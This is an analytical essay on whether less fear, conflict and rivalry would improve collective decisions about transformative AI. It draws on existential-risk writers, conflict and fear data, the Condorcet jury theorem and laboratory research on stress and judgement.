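# Would a calmer world make better decisions about transformative AI?

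## The argument that a calmer world would handle AI better

Some writers on humanity's long-term future hold that a world with less conflict and fear would make better collective decisions about transformative AI. This claim, the calm thesis, needs a defence even though it can sound obvious, because it combines several separate claims about people, governments and rivals. At least one of these has serious opponents, who think that fear gets governments to act.

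Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to explain the purpose of its AI grants. It defined this as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most newcomers misread the definition. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone also criticised it as vague in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its defenders offer examples, such as systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science, but it is far from clear when such advances would add up to a change as large as the industrial revolution. This vagueness matters little to the argument that a calmer world would handle AI better,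 which depends only on the decisions being very consequential and hard to reverse.

Some decisions about transformative AI might be impossible to reverse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia alongside extinction. Societies usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but they could not recover from a first existential catastrophe, so they have to rely on foresight. Ord thinks they have too little of it. In his view, humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".

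Ord's first example is a decision a few men made in terrible conditions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. The ventilator had broken, temperatures on board ranged from 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

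The story fits the argument for calm a little awkwardly, because Arkhipov judged well despite the same heat, explosions and lack of news. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the men's character.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked how anyone can judge an action by its effect on the very distant future, when nobody can trace consequences that far. He raised the question in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism (a movement to work out how to do the most good). Chess programs have the same problem because they cannot search every line of play to the end. They search some way ahead and then score the position with a rough formula that gives points for material, mobile pieces and a safe king. Bostrom wanted a formula of that kind for people who aim to minimise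 existential risk.

Bostrom's quantities were technology, insight and coordination. The best possible future needs a great deal of each: advanced technology to cure diseases and reach resources beyond the Earth, insight to use it wisely, and coordination so that people do not turn it on one another. That does not settle which of them to want more of now. Bostrom suggested that more insight and coordination might have to come before certain technologies, so that people are peaceful enough not to use them in war and wise enough not to blow themselves up by accident. One of his examples was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It belongs in a very good future, but people might want a certain amount of insight before they build it.

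To fill in the formula, he drew up a list of "signposts". A signpost is a quantity, and we try to learn whether more of it would be better or worse before we ask how anyone could change it. A useful signpost is a compromise between being clearly good or bad and being easy to measure and change. More "expected value" is better by definition, but it is hard to tell whether a particular action raises it. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count and change, but it is very hard to say whether a fuller room makes the future go better.

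Bostrom's slides gave short verdicts on twelve signposts, which he labelled very tentative. He said no to faster progress in computer hardware, because it would probably bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. He also said no to faster progress in AI itself. He said yes to a long lead for the leading AI team, since a team that was years ahead could slow down at the end and add safety measures. He also said yes to international peace and cooperation, but in the talk his only comment on it was "Looks good", which drew laughter from the audience.

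He was much less sure about preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes. His first reaction was that this also looked good, but the slide has a question mark, and he went on to say that it was very difficult to know whether the overall effect would be good or bad. Smaller disasters might lead people to put better safeguards in place against bigger ones. For a disaster large enough to bring down civilisation, the answer would depend on whether the people who rebuilt it were more or less careful than their predecessors.

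These verdicts support only part of the calm thesis. A calm world would have peace, which Bostrom gave a yes, and few shocks, which he gave a question mark. He also treated insight and coordination as separate quantities, and a world could have plenty of one and little of the other. The calm thesis links them by claiming that peace and freedom from fear make people judge better. Bostrom did not argue for that claim in the talk.

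Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that most kinds of disaster make war more likely. He was concerned with the politics of the survivors, because most catastrophes would leave some. In a 2008 survey that he cited, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the worst engineered pandemic would kill more than a million people, and a 2% chance that it would kill everyone. According to Tomasik, war speeds up technology, often through huge public investment, makes governments willing to run risks in order to be first, and creates hostility that blocks cooperation. Together these effects could produce a reckless race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Countries in such a race would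 build whatever crude system worked, whereas a more cautious world could look for a compromise among many people's values.

Tomasik's evidence that war leads to races was the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. Conflict with China led to India's bomb, the war of 1971 spurred Pakistan's programme, and conflict with its neighbours led to Israel's. These examples are accurate but a slightly unfair test, because bombs have no use apart from conflict, whereas AI has plenty of paying customers in peacetime. Tomasik also thought it most plausible that governments would build AGI or at least control it, although he mentioned that fierce competition between companies could be risky too. By 2023, as Ord recounted in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), some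 of the largest companies on Earth were racing one another to build and release AI. No war between great powers had started this race, so a race can begin without one, though a war could still make a race worse.

Tomasik offered the least support for the first step in the chain, from disaster to war. He called it likely in general and wanted more work on which disasters it holds for. He also considered counterarguments. A shared danger might unite hostile groups, and a damaged economy might slow technology and leave more time for reflection, though it might equally slow the growth of wisdom. He gave these some weight but judged that harm usually leads to more harm, since wars tend to cause further wars. He thought promoting cooperation directly was more promising because it involves fewer uncertain steps to reach the goal.

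In 2015 Tomasik added a note saying that he had become less hopeful about work on catastrophic risks. He was writing partly for people who care only about reducing suffering and who fear that a humanity spread through space would create more of it. He now thought some disasters had a real chance of causing extinction as well as mayhem, which weakened the case for preventing them by those readers' standards. His reason doesn't apply to readers who want humanity to survive, and it has little bearing on whether disasters lead to war and war leads to an AI race.

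Ord estimated the effect of war by treating it as a risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk without being the catastrophe itself. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* calls the opposite, a condition that lowers the risk, a security factor. People who study existential risk usually divide it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. A risk factor can raise the risk from several causes at once, as smoking raises the risk of several diseases. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview from 2020, Ord imagined a button that would rule out any war between great powers for the next century. He guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total at about one in six, so the button would reduce it by about one in sixty, or between one and two percentage points. Asteroids, by comparison,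 pose a risk far below one per cent. Ord wanted people who would admire a colleague for working on asteroids to take work on relations between China and America just as seriously.

The figure is Ord's personal estimate and does not come from a model. He gave two reasons for it, that countries would cooperate better and that they would build fewer weapons. The second reason goes beyond the calm thesis, because fewer weapons would make the world safer even if its leaders judged no better than before. His remarks on climate change are more relevant to judgement. He guessed at a contribution of between 0.1% and 1%, mostly because a warming world strains governments and the relations between them, and uses up capacity they need for other problems.

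Ord warned that almost anything people already value, such as better education, might count as a security factor. Someone who likes that sort of work can then describe it as a defence against extinction, and effort shifts from neglected, specific dangers to causes so broad that one more person makes hardly any difference. World peace is a fairly good example of such a cause.

When Ord returned to his estimates in February 2024, the world had become less calm. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States was set to expire, and he judged that nuclear risk had risen. He thought the racing between AI companies was bad. Yet he also described a remarkable improvement in AI governance over the same period, including a 2023 declaration on AI safety signed by 28 countries and the European Union. Nobody can infer much from a few years in which so much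 happened, including the release of ChatGPT. Still, this pattern is not what one would expect from a simple version of the calm thesis.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Bostrom nor Tomasik nor Ord laid the argument out step by step. Assembled from their work, with the missing steps put in, it has five premises:

1. Fear and conflict worsen individual judgement.
2. The damage carries over to the bodies that decide, such as cabinets, legislatures and company boards.
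3. Rivalry makes even clear-headed actors accept more risk.
4. Calm would not take away more, in useful attention and political will, than it saves by preventing that damage.
5. Someone can make the world, or the deciding bodies, calmer in time.

Premises 1 and 2 concern psychology, and both have to hold. Frightened people's bad reasoning would matter little if committees, advisers and procedures corrected their mistakes, but an organisation could just as well amplify panic as dampen it. Premise 3 concerns incentives, and it can hold even if nobody is afraid or confused. A company may cut its safety testing after careful thought because it expects that a competitor would otherwise release first.

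Fear and rivalry could each lead to worse decisions without the other, and they call for different remedies. If fear ruins judgement but rivalry adds little, giving decision-makers more time, more rest and better procedures would bring much of the benefit of a calmer world, even if the world stayed tense. If rivalry is the main trouble, calming people would change little while the race went on, but an enforceable agreement between two governments might change a lot, even if both were still very frightened.

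If premise 4 is false, the argument fails even if the first three premises are true. Bostrom's uncertainty about smaller catastrophes is relevant to this premise, because a world without shocks may also fail to regulate anything. Together, the first four premises determine what Bostrom would call the sign of calm, meaning whether it helps or harms. Premise 5 concerns leverage, which he set aside. Without that premise, the calm thesis could be true but have no practical use.

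Tomasik argues that war affects AI, but AI may also affect the risk of war, which could make a calmer world harder to achieve in time. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers a period in which AI automates scientific research and so speeds up weapons development. Some of the conditions that now keep the peace could then weaken or disappear, raising the risk of war. If so, calm would be hardest to achieve in the years when it would be most valuable.

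### The decisions at stake in late 2026

Companies and governments are already making the kind of choices the calm thesis is about, including how fast to develop AI, what to regulate and what to agree with rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow their most advanced work. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reported that major developers backed him, while policymakers around the world struggled to agree on a response. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, also agreed that development should slow, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed that putting this into practice would be harder. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Regulation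 is also unsettled. Amodei has asked the American government to impose rules he designed on every company at the frontier, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cited the White House as saying that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", while their talks on trade and military matters continued.

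## What "calm" and "collective wisdom" mean

"Calm" can mean at least five things here: no war, no acute crisis, little fear, little rivalry, and enough time to decide. Each would help decisions in a different way, and although they often occur together, a world can have some without the others. In late 2026, for example, rival governments and AI companies have found some common ground, yet states fought in more armed conflicts in 2025 than in any other year since 1946, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026).

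### Five kinds of calm

War is organised fighting, between states or inside one. A crisis is a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat, with little time to respond and high uncertainty. Either can occur without the other. The Cuban Missile Crisis happened while the superpowers were formally at peace, and a war in its fourth year may leave ministers weeks for other matters. Fear is a state of mind, and some of the people who feel it may have no part in the decision. Rivalry is a matter of incentives, since one side loses something when the other gets ahead. Time to decide depends on the deadline, which can come from an invasion, a competitor or an election.

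For the calm thesis, war and crisis matter mainly because they produce fear and rivalry and use up time.

Complacency and slowness can both look like calm from the outside. Complacency is an unfounded belief that a danger is small, whereas a calm person can think a danger is enormous. A bomb-disposal officer, for example, should recognize the danger and still keep steady hands. Slowness describes the time spent on a decision, whereas calm depends on the time available. A committee with a year to decide may need only an afternoon.

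Consensus is a poor sign of calm, since people can agree out of haste or deference. *The Wisdom of Crowds* (Roussin, 2014), a review of a book on group decisions, describes Philippe Urfalino's study of the French and American committees that evaluate medicines. These committees settle a question once nobody objects any longer. Urfalino called the consensus "apparent" because some members partly defer to more competent colleagues. That may be a sensible way to assess a drug, but an observer who saw only the unanimous result could not tell how many members had thought the question through.

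Public inattention is the hardest of these to tell apart from calm, because a quiet public may be unconcerned or privately worried. Pedro Conceição of the United Nations Development Programme raised the second possibility in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*. People across the world care more about climate change than they believe others do, and those who think they are in a minority may not speak up.

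Four imaginary cases show how far the different kinds of calm can come apart.

| Case | War | Crisis | Fear | Rivalry | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peaceful world that ignores AI | None | None | Little | Little | Plenty, but unused |
| A country at war whose cabinet deliberates well | Yes | At times | High in the country, low in the cabinet room | High | Some, because the cabinet protects it |
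| Two friendly states racing for profit | None | None | Little | High | Little |
| A frightened public with a patient regulator | None | None | High in the public, low in the regulator's office | Could be either | Plenty |

The peaceful world has every kind of calm and may still do worst, because nobody in it has asked what to do about AI. A defender of the calm thesis can reply that it compares two worlds that give AI equal attention. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful, since real peace might well reduce attention, and the comparison would then leave out one of the main effects of calm. It seems better to treat attention as a separate quantity and ask how calm affects it.

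In the example of the wartime cabinet, it is unclear who has to be calm. Perhaps only the ministers do, and not the whole country. The two friendly states already have all the goodwill their diplomats could achieve, but both are still in a hurry. Their friendship might help indirectly, because governments that trust each other should find it easier to agree on a limit to how fast they move.

The frightened public could help or harm the patient regulator. Its fear might supply the budget and the legal powers that the regulator needs, or it might push legislators into a rash law over the regulator's head. An average level of fear for the whole country would miss this difference entirely. (Whether the public is right to be frightened of AI is a further question.)

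### How calm the world is now

Researchers have good counts of war. Uppsala University recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 in which a state fought on at least one side. Thirteen of them, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths within the year. Eight conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023 and the most since the data begin in 1946. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

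The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of these deaths. Attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before, and *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) attributed the increase to Sudan. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013. *Conflict trends* used the Uppsala data but put total deaths above 255,000, while a release from its publisher, the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, gives 245,000. The difference is too small to affect the trend. None of these figures covers 2026. On 28 February of that year, Israel and the United States began massive air attacks on Iran, and Iran responded against American allies in the region (Geopolitical Risk Observatory, *GRO Risk Index*, 2026).

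By this measure the world is less calm than it was. But the totals are a rough guide to the conditions in which people make decisions about AI, because they count every conflict equally. A war between the United States and China would add only one to the count of 65 but would probably affect the development of AI more than all the others together.

Tension and crisis are harder to count than battles, so economists count newspaper articles about them. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, tallied coverage of geopolitical tensions back to 1900, using three newspapers for the long series and ten for the years since 1985. Their index jumps around the two world wars, at the start of the Korean War, during the Cuban Missile Crisis and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, replaced the keyword search with a language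 model that reads each article and scores its geopolitical risk from 0 to 1, and they set the index's 1985–2019 average at 100. They also publish separate series for pairs of countries, with one as initiator and the other as respondent. The series for America and China would be a reasonable measure of rivalry between those two governments, but it would not cover rivalry between companies.

These indices have two other weaknesses. Caldara and Iacoviello acknowledge that the country series reflect the American view of each country. The indices also follow the news, so an index could be low in the week before a war. *Assessing structural geopolitical risk*, a note from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, points out that most such indicators track events, uncertainty or perceptions and leave out the conditions that make shocks likely.

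Surveys are the obvious way to measure fear. The pollster Gallup asks people in about 140 countries whether they felt various emotions during a lot of the previous day. In 2025, 38% reported worry and 36% stress, up eight and seven percentage points since 2006, according to Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026). Gallup has also found that distress is more common in less peaceful societies, so low fear and low conflict tend to go together. But conflict can rise without fear rising. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths from organised violence rose by nearly a third, while the share of people who had worried a lot went from 39% to 38%.

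One reason may be that most people's worries are about their own lives. Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* reports that health problems and trouble affording food predict a country's score for negative experiences. To test the calm thesis, a survey would need to ask people what they fear and, ideally, whether it has happened to them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) does this for everyday dangers. It found that 17% of adults had been harmed by severe weather in the past two years and that, across the hazards it covers, more people worry about harm than experience it. That alone does not make the worry excessive, since people can sensibly worry about things that have not happened yet.

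The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) received usable answers from 1,302 experts and leaders in August and September 2025. About 900 of them chose a word for the world's outlook, from "calm" to "stormy". Half expected a turbulent or stormy two years, and 1% expected calm. The survey defined calm as a negligible risk of global catastrophes. That would make the calm thesis nearly true by definition, because a world at negligible risk of catastrophe has already dealt with the dangers of AI, among other things. The thesis is worth testing only if calm refers to conditions that exist before the decision and could turn out not to help.

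General statistics capture time to decide less well than any other kind of calm. Researchers would have to measure it separately for each decision, for example by counting the days between a company's announcement that a model is ready and the model's release.

### What counts as a better decision

A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has made a bad decision with a good outcome. Most people judge his decision by the risk he took, and the same standard suits decisions about AI. If transformative AI arrives and all goes well, nobody will be able to rerun history to find out whether governments were wise or lucky. So researchers usually study how decisions are made. They ask whether decision-makers looked for information, heard objections and considered alternatives, or they score speeches for integrative complexity, which is how far a text recognises several viewpoints and connects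 them.

We can call one decision better than another if, given the information the deciders could have had, it offers a better chance of results that the people affected would endorse on reflection. A good process is worth having only if it tends to produce good outcomes, and that has to be shown. Otherwise we might define a good process as an unhurried and unworried one, which would make calm better by definition, without any evidence.

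The definition includes "on reflection" because a group can be very good at getting what it wants and still want the wrong thing. Tomasik feared that governments at war would race to build whatever crude AI worked. A war cabinet might do that skillfully, listening to every scientist and meeting every deadline. Its deliberation would be excellent by most measures of process, but everyone would be better off if the cabinet failed.

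Scholars of collective wisdom have not settled whether wisdom includes choosing goals. Roussin explained that most contributors to Landemore and Elster's *Collective Wisdom* (2012) took wisdom to be an ability to track the truth, whether that meant true statements, accurate predictions or the best solutions to practical problems. The philosopher Daniel Andler objected that this confuses wisdom with intelligence, and preferred to define wisdom as the art of making long-term predictions from extensive experience. Elster also included a shared concern for justice and the common good.

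Andler's definition fits transformative AI badly because nobody has any experience of it. Experience with other technologies may help, but only if AI resembles them. Elster's addition is harder to leave out. In this debate, collective wisdom means the ability of a group or society to judge well what to aim for and what will happen, and to act together on that judgement. A society can therefore fail at choosing aims, at forecasting or at acting together, and fear might help with some of these and hurt others. For example, it might make people's forecasts worse but make them more willing to act.

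Psychologists who study wisdom in individuals have also included both thinking and morals in it. Grossmann (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, described wise reasoning as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering several perspectives, and being able to balance one's own interests against those of others and the short term against the long. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, an earlier survey of wisdom researchers by Grossmann and colleagues found that the researchers' definitions most often shared moral aspirations and the monitoring of one's own thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) separates rules of thumb for handling a problem from strategies for managing those rules. For example, "Release a model only after it passes its safety tests" is a rule of thumb, while noticing that the tests are no longer informative requires a strategy for managing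 the rules.

Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020) argued in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* that wisdom depends on a person's surroundings as well as on character. They pointed out that people are more inclined to reason wisely about social problems than about personal ones, even though they know more about the personal ones. This is encouraging for the calm thesis in one respect, because if surroundings matter that much, peaceful surroundings might help.

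But it does not follow that they are necessary. The University of Waterloo quoted Grossmann as hoping that a shared model of wisdom would help researchers combat foolishness "during these times of heightened risk and anxiety", so he evidently thought that people could learn to reason better while the anxiety lasted. The measures of wisdom are also weak, and a wisdom score for governments is unlikely soon. Grossmann warned that researchers rely too much on questionnaires without any context, and that people may describe themselves in flattering terms. He also mentioned new work on conditions in which the features of wisdom do harm.

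### The Condorcet jury theorem

A much simpler model shows how the quality of a group's decision depends on its members. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. A group with an odd number of members, to avoid ties, votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half (the assumption of competence). The members are also independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Condorcet proved that the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right when the group is very large.

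Suppose that a committee of eleven votes on whether a new AI system is safe enough to release, and that each member has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is right is about 75%, so the committee is more reliable than any one of its members.

Fear could make each member of this committee a worse judge, which lowers competence, or it could make them all follow one person, which destroys independence. The figures in the table are invented to show how the model works, since nobody has measured how much worse a committee judges when its members are afraid.

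| The committee of eleven | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | 60% | 75% |
| Fear makes each member a worse judge | 55% | 63% |
| Fear makes everyone copy one member half the time | 60% | 68% |
| Fear does both | 55% | 59% |
| Everyone copies half the time, but closer attention makes each a better judge | 65% | 75% |
| Each member is wrong more often than right | 45% | 37% |

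When everyone copies one member half the time, the committee is right 60% of the time when they copy and 75% when they don't, or about 68% overall. A psychologist who tested the members one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each is still right 60% of the time. Experiments on frightened individuals can therefore miss part of the harm that fear does to a group. If fear does both kinds of damage, the committee of eleven does slightly worse than one calm member deciding alone.

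Alarm could improve the committee's decisions by making members pay closer attention, which counts against the calm thesis. If it makes them read safety reports they would otherwise have skipped, and each member's chance of being right rises from 60% to 65%, the improvement makes up for all the copying. Eleven calm members who had read nothing would be guessing, and their majority would be right half the time. They would do worse than the committee whose members fear had reduced to 55% each. To tell whether calm or fear leads to better decisions, one would therefore need to know how much fear changes competence, how much it changes independence, and how much attention people would have paid without it.

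When members are right less than 50% of the time, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. If each member is right 45% of the time, a committee of eleven is right 37% of the time and an assembly of 101 only about 16%. Some writers think that this happens in practice. According to Roussin, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters are systematically mistaken about economics and that experts should decide economic policy. Landemore disagreed. In *Democratic Reason* (2008), she described inclusive deliberation and majority rule as ways to draw on the distributed intelligence of the many, and in the later volume she argued that the variety in how people think gives democracy an advantage over rule by experts. If a scare or a comforting story misled most people about AI in the same direction, Caplan's side would have the stronger argument for as long as the mistake lasted.

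People's judgments are rarely independent, even when nobody copies anybody. People who vote in secret may still have read the same misleading report or sat in the same noisy room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes, and one of its examples is heat, which all the officers on the B-59 endured. Common causes limit how accurate a group can become by adding members. In a more realistic version of the theorem, members are usually but not always good judges, and a very large group is right in about as many cases as the shared evidence is helpful, plus half the cases in which it is neutral. If the evidence is helpful in 70% of cases, neutral in 10% and misleading in 20%, the limit is 75%, however many people vote. War could lower that limit through secrecy and propaganda even if every citizen stayed calm.

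Discussion also has mixed effects. It makes members' views more alike, because they end up with the same information, but it also gives each of them more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that discussion usually improves competence, but that groups sometimes spread bad evidence or follow a bad leader. Time to decide therefore matters in its own right, since a committee without time to talk gets none of the benefit. A relaxed committee can still waste that time, and a friendly one may defer to its chair as readily as a frightened one.

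### What the theorem leaves out

Condorcet's committee already has a question to decide, but the peaceful world that ignores AI never takes up the question of AI at all, so better voters would not help it.

Real decisions about AI also have more than two options. A government could ban a system, license it, require tests, fund a rival project or wait. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that a large group of independent voters will still almost certainly choose correctly when the option with the most votes wins, as long as each voter is more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. With five options, this holds even if each voter has only a 30% chance of picking the right option and a 17.5% chance of picking each wrong one.

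Some mistakes can be much worse than others. Delaying a safe system by six months does some harm, but releasing one that causes an existential catastrophe does permanent harm. Groups can allow for this by requiring more than a majority, as the Soviet navy in effect did on the submarine B-59, where three officers had to agree before the crew could fire a nuclear torpedo. If each officer had a 40% chance of wrongly agreeing, and they judged independently, all three would have agreed about 6% of the time. If they had all followed one officer half the time and judged independently otherwise, the figure would have been 23%. Giving each person a veto is a good protection against the worst mistake, but it depends heavily on them thinking for themselves.

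Conflicting values are a deeper problem, because the theorem needs a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. Some of the people Tomasik addressed cared only about reducing suffering, while others care most about humanity's survival. They could agree on every forecast and still want different things from AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difficulty in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it has no correct answer. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A committee that asks whether an AI system is "safe enough" has the same problem until it specifies for whom and compared with what.

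Finally, members may not vote for what they believe, even when they all want the right answer. Imagine a juror on a jury of nine who thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four, which would mean that more competent people believe the defendant is innocent than she had assumed. So she votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine thought guilty. But she assumes that the others are voting sincerely, which would be false if they reasoned as she does, and jurors may simply prefer to be honest. Rivals have a more ordinary reason to mislead, since a company that fears being overtaken may vote to call its system safe whatever it privately believes.

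## What fear, stress and war do to individual judgement

The first premise of the calm thesis is that fear and conflict worsen individual judgement. In the imaginary committee of eleven, fear lowered each member's chance of being right from 60% to 55%, but those figures were only illustrative. Psychologists have measured similar effects, though mostly in students under mild stress, with small sums of money at stake.

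### From a threat to a choice

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) divided the path from a crisis to a decision into stages. The first is a situation, such as a report that a rival has moved its missiles. The decision-maker perceives a threat to something he values, perhaps his country's safety or his own reputation, and feels anxious or afraid. How he copes with that feeling affects what information he looks for, which options he considers and how he weighs them before choosing.

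In this model, fear affects the choice only through how a person copes with it. Two equally frightened ministers can therefore decide very differently, and leaders who learned to cope better might decide better even if the world were no calmer. A bad first reaction may do little harm if there is time to recover from it. When China entered the Korean War, President Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and then settled down to deal with the crisis. A sudden attack might not leave a leader time to recover.

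George took much of his account of coping from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who set out five patterns in *Decision Making* (1977). When advisers warn a minister about a new AI system, for example, the pattern she falls into depends on whether she sees a serious risk, whether she hopes to find a good solution, and whether she thinks she has time to look for it.

| What the minister believes | Pattern | What she does |
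|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as before is safe | Unconflicted inertia | Ignores the warning |
| Carrying on is risky, but the obvious alternative is safe | Unconflicted change | Adopts the first proposal without checking it |
| Every option is risky and there is no better one to find | Defensive avoidance | Puts the decision off, or talks herself into one option |
| There may be a better option, but no time to find it | Hypervigilance | Searches in a panic and grabs whatever promises relief |
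| There may be a better option, and there is time to find it | Vigilance | Searches widely and weighs what she finds |

Defensive avoidance can look like calm. A minister who decides that the matter can wait may stop thinking about it and stop asking for information. If a deadline forces her to choose, she may exaggerate the merits of one option and the faults of the others, which George called bolstering. She will feel better, but she may decide sooner than she had to and miss further advice.

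Vigilance usually produces the best decisions, and it requires some worry. The minister in the first row of the table feels no stress and does nothing. The vigilant minister has time, which the panicking one lacks, and hope of finding a workable option, which the avoidant one lacks. Janis and Mann's model therefore supports giving people time and workable options more strongly than it supports keeping them unafraid.

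George used an inverted U to summarise experiments on stress and performance. As stress rises from a low level, people do better, because a sense of threat makes them more alert and more receptive to information. When stress becomes too intense or lasts too long, they do worse. According to George, people working through a difficult problem under acute stress miss important parts of the situation, fall back on solutions that worked before, resist information that challenges their beliefs and pay less attention to the long term. They also come to think that they have few options themselves, while their opponent could still prevent the disaster. If both sides in a dispute think this, each will wait for the other to give way.

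George doubted that the curve had much practical use. Its shape differs from one person to another. Each person's turning point also differs between tasks, and can move from one occasion to the next even for the same task. It also depends on whether the person works in a group and how its leader runs it. Knowing that the curve exists would not help an aide judge whether a particular president had passed the turning point on a particular night.

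The curve is also hard to refute. George admitted that historians cannot directly measure how much stress a leader felt, so they cannot easily tell moderate stress from acute stress. They may be tempted to call the stress moderate whenever the decision turned out well. Experimenters can at least measure stress before they know how people will decide.

### Stress in the laboratory

Many experimenters produce stress with the Trier Social Stress Test. A participant gives a speech, usually for an imaginary job, to stern judges in white coats, and then counts down aloud from a number such as 2,047 in steps of 17. The test reliably raises cortisol, a stress hormone. It is unpleasant, but very little depends on how well the speech goes.

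Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets from stress experiments, with 1,829 participants, in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016). Stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more eagerly and made worse decisions, by 0.17 standard deviations on average, which means the average stressed person did worse than about 57% of the unstressed. The harm appeared almost entirely in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy (0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 in other tasks), which suggests that stress worsened decisions by making people gamble more.

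Other experiments have produced conflicting results even on that. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists several in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, one in which it made men more cautious, and some in which the sexes did not differ. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), a brain-imaging study, participants chose the risky option less often after stress. Timing may explain some of the conflict. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* compared choices made immediately, 20 minutes and 45 minutes after the stress began, and found that the direction of the effect changed over that period.

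Willingness to take risks is a poor measure of judgement, since a bold person and a cautious one may both be reasoning well. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined many experiments on abilities that nearly every decision needs. It found that stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind, and cognitive flexibility, which lets people switch between ways of thinking. The loss of flexibility fits George's claim that stressed people become rigid.

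The clearest test of decision quality uses puzzles with a right answer. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), showed 42 participants, mostly students, sets of eight items that each had a value and a weight. They had up to 40 seconds to say whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They attempted 72 puzzles after a stress test and 72 on another day after a harmless version of it, and got about 80% right overall. Among the 27 whose cortisol rose clearly, an increase in cortisol of one standard deviation went with a 1.7-percentage-point fall in accuracy.

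Most of that harm came when people ran out of time. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on puzzles where they used all 40 seconds and by 0.7 points on the others, a drop that could easily have been chance. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, concludes that stress alone had "little to no effect" on decision quality. But Doroc and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and they did not vary the time limit. People ran out of time partly because they found a puzzle hard, so the harm from stress may depend on a puzzle's difficulty as much as on time pressure.

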